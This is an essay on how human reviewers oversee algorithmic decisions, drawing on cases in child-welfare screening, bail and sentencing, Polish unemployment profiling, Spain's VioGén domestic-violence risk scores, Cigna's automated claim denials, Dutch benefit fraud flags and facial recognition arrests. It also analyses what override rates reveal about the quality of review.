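Call screeners at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate a caller's concerns about a child. Since August 2016, a tool has scored most calls from 1 to 20 using records on the family, such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. Screeners also have what the caller told them, which the tool doesn't use, and they have overridden its scores fairly often and with some skill. Reviewers elsewhere have had the same formal power and hardly used it, often because they had no time or because agreeing was safer.

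### Screeners who had information of their own

For a while, a software fault gave the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record, so some of the scores on screen were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and two colleagues used this fault to study the screeners. They recalculated the scores and found that the screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the ones on screen, even though the screeners had never seen the correct scores.

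The screeners were best at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of the underrated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then opened cases for more than half of the underrated families they visited and 15% of the rest, so the screeners' suspicions seem to have been right.

Screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. When the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. Screeners still closed 34% of these calls, and 43% of those labelled only because of the fault.

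The gap between those figures is fairly small. If one label in five was a mistake, the screeners would have rejected 43% of the wrong labels and about 32% of the right ones, a ratio of less than 1.4. But a "right" label means only that the tool had worked as its designers intended. A screener might reasonably close a call with a correct score of 19 because a social worker had visited the family the week before.

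De-Arteaga and her colleagues think it helped that screeners could still open the original records, which were accurate, and had time to read them. The screeners had also learned the job before the tool arrived. The researchers could not test which of these factors mattered, and people hired later may do worse without that experience. The screeners do not seem to have realized that the tool was broken, even while they were correcting its results. The county disclosed the fault itself, which the researchers praise as unusual.

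### Judges who disagreed often

American judges have far more authority than call screeners, and many have used it to overrule risk scores. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that the economist Alex Albright found they did so more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more often.

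Differences between counties in how often judges follow recommendations can widen a racial gap even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Suppose an algorithm recommends release for 90 white and 10 black defendants in one county, where judges follow 80% of the recommendations. In another county, it recommends release for 50 of each, and judges follow 40%. Across both counties, 66% of the white defendants but only 47% of the black defendants are released without paying, a gap that no judge could see from her own cases alone.

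Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia's courts used in sentencing. Judges often gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores suggested. The algorithm rated young people as risky because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The judges were pursuing a purpose that the score left out, so it would be wrong to count these overrides as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac also reported that racial gaps grew in the courts that seemed to use the scores most, so following the algorithm did not guarantee equal treatment.

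Reviewers may also correct errors in one direction more than the other. In Maryland, officials sometimes miscalculated the sentences that guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the opposite, catching underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates. This may be because the worst mistake a screener can make is to close a call about a child in danger.

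### Clerks who worked around the computer

Clerks at Polish job centres are probably the clearest case of reviewers who rarely used their power. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into profiles that determined what help each could apply for. A clerk interviewed the person and entered the answers, which each scored from 0 to 8 points. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third.

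Clerks could refuse the profile the computer chose, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* suggest that they did so in just under 1% of cases. Most lacked the time to consider a decision in detail and feared repercussions from supervisors if anyone later questioned an override. A clerk who accepted a bad profile could say that the computer had chosen it.

A very accurate algorithm might need no more corrections than that, but this one was poor. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions rather than the results of analysis. If even one profile in ten was wrong, the clerks' overrides could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors.

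Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it openly. The low figure therefore does not mean that they trusted the system. Some worked around it instead. A clerk might, for instance, choose interview answers that she knew would produce the profile she wanted. This could help the person being profiled, but the ministry's records would show that the clerk and the computer had agreed.

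The unemployed depended heavily on these clerks. As Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out, unemployed people had no right to question or appeal their profile. Anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out the profiling rules in a statute, and the government abandoned the system the following year.

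### Scoring the risk of another attack

Spanish police use the VioGén system to estimate how likely a woman who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the system assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. A woman at a high level may get regular patrols near her home, while one at a low level gets mainly follow-up calls. Officers can raise the level if they see more danger.

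Spanish police seldom overrule Viogén, the algorithm they use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officials told the New York Times that police accept about 95% of its scores, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's investigation. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, as does reframetech, a German project on algorithms, which attributes it to a 2014 study. All three sources may be repeating one old measurement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The figures also describe earlier protocols than the one introduced in January 2025 by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025).

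Officers often had little chance to learn more about a case than they had entered into the software. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that few officers had training in gender violence and that some relied blindly on the software. Raising a risk level also requires patrols that a station may not have. A commander in Seville, where about 20 new cases arrive each day, said his force could not protect every victim.

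Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022, after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours had heard her screams, but they told the Times that nobody interviewed them. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The officer could have raised the rating but would have needed a reason, which the neighbours might have provided.

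Of 98 women in judicial reports who were killed after an assessment, 55 (56%) had a risk score of negligible or low. Among all active cases in 2024, 83% were at those levels. This rough comparison suggests that the scores carry some information, since women who were later killed were less likely than others to have a low one. The Interior Ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. It also credits VioGén with helping to reduce repeat attacks from 40% of cases to about 15%. But the government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm, so nobody else can establish how much the algorithm contributed to that fall.

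Judges were supposed to be a second check. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman's husband punched and choked her, and VioGén rated the risk to her as negligible. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye, and the judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge had relied partly on the same score as the first reviewer, so the judge's review added much less protection than a fresh assessment would have.

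### A second for each claim

Officers in Spain interview the woman whose risk they assess, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Software compared the code for each test or treatment with the diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds over each.

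That comes to about 100 hours of work across all the doctors involved. At the benefits officer's 4.2 minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 21,000 hours. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. The executive who developed the system said reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

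Decisions about what went on the list mattered more. In 2014 Cigna was paying for a test of the nervous system without looking at patients' files. It added the test to the list after estimating that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. A doctor who disagreed could have opened a few files, but she would have been opposing a decision that executives had already made for all of them.

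The Cigna Group replied in *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* that the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. Patients have already been treated by then, and a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the process just matches codes and does not involve an algorithm.

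This answer is partly fair. Matching codes against a public list is much easier to check than a machine-learning score, and many denials may have been correct. But a matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor had to see. It does not show whether anyone examined the other 6%. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and declined to explain further.

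People could get a real review by appealing, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor had more time to review the case but upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. The patient would have had difficulty proving one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his records and found the test justified, seven months after he had taken it.

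Patients have sued Cigna, which argued that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors used the system. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading of the insurance plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not provide oversight.

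The judge had to assume at that stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had behaved this way. He found that the system had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the parties are still gathering evidence and the trial is set for November 2027.

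### Flags without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise it. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had flagged an application. They could look for something wrong with the application, but they could not tell whether the model had good reason to flag it, or notice when nationality had raised its score.

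Better reviewers would have prevented only some of the harm, because an official could have applied the rules correctly and still ruined a family. The authority also demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over small errors or missing documents, and the highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and the government resigned in January 2021.

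Reviewers in private companies may not even see the cases that an algorithm rejects. The ICO's March 2026 report on recruitment at more than 30 employers found that they often used the label "decision support" when nobody was meaningfully involved. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top 20 applications, the tool has rejected the other 480, although the employer can truthfully say that a person chose whom to interview.

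### What an override rate can show

Regulators and journalists often use override rates to judge whether review is real, and the Polish and Spanish figures look damning. But the rate depends on the quality of the algorithm as well as on the reviewer. If p is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, and h and f are the shares of wrong and right ones that the reviewer overrules, the override rate r is

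r = ph + (1 − p)f

An inspector who knows only r cannot work out h or f. The table shows four imaginary offices, each with 1,000 recommendations.

| Office | Wrong at first | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 300 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 270 |
| C | 100 | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| D | 100 | 300 | 60 | 240 | 280 |

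Offices A, B and C each override 5% of recommendations, about the same rate as the police using VioGén. Reviewers in A are excellent, those in B help a little but miss most of the errors, and those in C do no better than chance. Office D has by far the highest override rate and does the most damage.

A low rate can still be strong evidence if the inspector knows something about p. Reviewers cannot correct more errors than they make overrides, so h can be no larger than r/p. The criticism of Poland's algorithm is therefore very important for interpreting its override rate. However, the bound covers only recorded overrides and does not account for clerks who steer the result through the answers they enter. Spanish officers also make many judgements before VioGén produces a score, such as whether a husband has shown controlling behaviour.

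It is harder to measure p when the algorithm predicts the future. About 14% of women whom VioGén rated as low risk reported further harm. That doesn't mean 14% of the ratings were wrong, because some women at low risk will still be harmed. An override can also prevent the harm that would have shown it was justified. If an officer raises a woman's risk level and patrols keep her husband away, the records will show a high-risk rating and no attack, and the override will look unnecessary.

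The best evidence therefore comes from cases where someone independently knows the right answer. In Allegheny, a software fault created such cases by accident, and an agency could create them deliberately by planting errors. Without the fault, researchers would have known that screeners rejected a third of the "mandatory" labels, but not whether screeners were more likely to reject the mistaken ones.

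### Who gets blamed and who pays

Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher, told the New York Times that people credit the system when it succeeds, and when it fails they blame whoever should have been monitoring it. An experiment on car crashes partly supports her claim. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person.

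The second situation is the usual one in a benefits office. The algorithm wrongly recommends stopping a payment, the officer wrongly approves the recommendation, and people may focus on the officer's mistake. But they might judge a paperwork error differently from a fatal crash, and the experiment did not measure how much they would blame the agency that set the officer's quota.

Detroit's police chief blamed his investigators for the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software matched a still from a shop's security video to his driving licence photograph, and held him for about 30 hours. The companies that supplied the technology also blamed the investigators, and could say that a match was only a lead.

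They had a point, because the investigators did have the power to look for other evidence. Instead, the investigators showed a set of photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. The software had already searched a huge collection of photographs for a face like the one in the video, so someone comparing the same video with the result was likely to see the same resemblance. The police department had let its investigators treat this kind of identification as a check on the software.

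The first public statements in Detroit fit Green's argument about blame and front-line staff well, but later events fit it less well. In 2024 the city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on facial recognition alone, or go straight from a match to a photo line-up. In Spain, Escarraman's family won a verdict against the state in 2020. The American patients are suing Cigna, not the doctors who signed, and in the Netherlands the government resigned.

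The moral crumple zone seems to describe early blame better than eventual legal responsibility. This is more reassuring for reviewers than for the people harmed. Escarraman's family waited four years for a verdict, and Williams waited as long for his settlement. Many others never reach a court. Only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their VioGén score, and someone who doesn't know that an algorithm has rated her is unlikely to blame it or the ministry that runs it.

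### The powers that reviewers lacked

The table compares the four cases with the fullest record of reviewers' working conditions.

| | Information | Time | Cost of disagreeing | Recorded overrides | Who answered for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | The call and the original records | Enough to open the records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | 34% of "mandatory" labels | The county disclosed the fault |
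| Poland | An interview | Too little to consider most cases in detail | Possible trouble with supervisors | Just under 1% | The government ended the system |
| Spain | An interview and police records, often incomplete | Over 100 victims per officer in some places | Patrols that the station may not have | About 5% | The state, in one lawsuit |
| Cigna | Codes, but no patient file | 1.2 seconds | More work, and a lower count on the scorecard | No published figure | The company, if it loses at trial |

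Reviewers had formal authority in every case. They most often lacked time, in every case but Allegheny, and so missed much of the information they could have gathered. The next most common obstacle was the difficulty or risk of disagreeing, though a little of either need not stop reviewers. Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject the highest scores and still rejected a third of them, perhaps because they could point to something in the records. Polish clerks seem to have feared that a supervisor would hold the override itself against them.

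None of the reviewers had a say in whether to use the system. This sometimes mattered more than what they could do in a single case. A Cigna doctor could not take the nerve test off the list, and a Kentucky judge could not make judges in other counties follow the same policy she did.

These cases overrepresent failures of human review, because journalists and researchers look into systems that have hurt people, and an office where reviewers correct a few errors each week rarely makes the news. The cases are better evidence of what makes reviewers ineffective than of how often this happens. A law that only gave reviewers the right to override would have changed very little in Poland, in Spain or at Cigna, because reviewers there already had that right.
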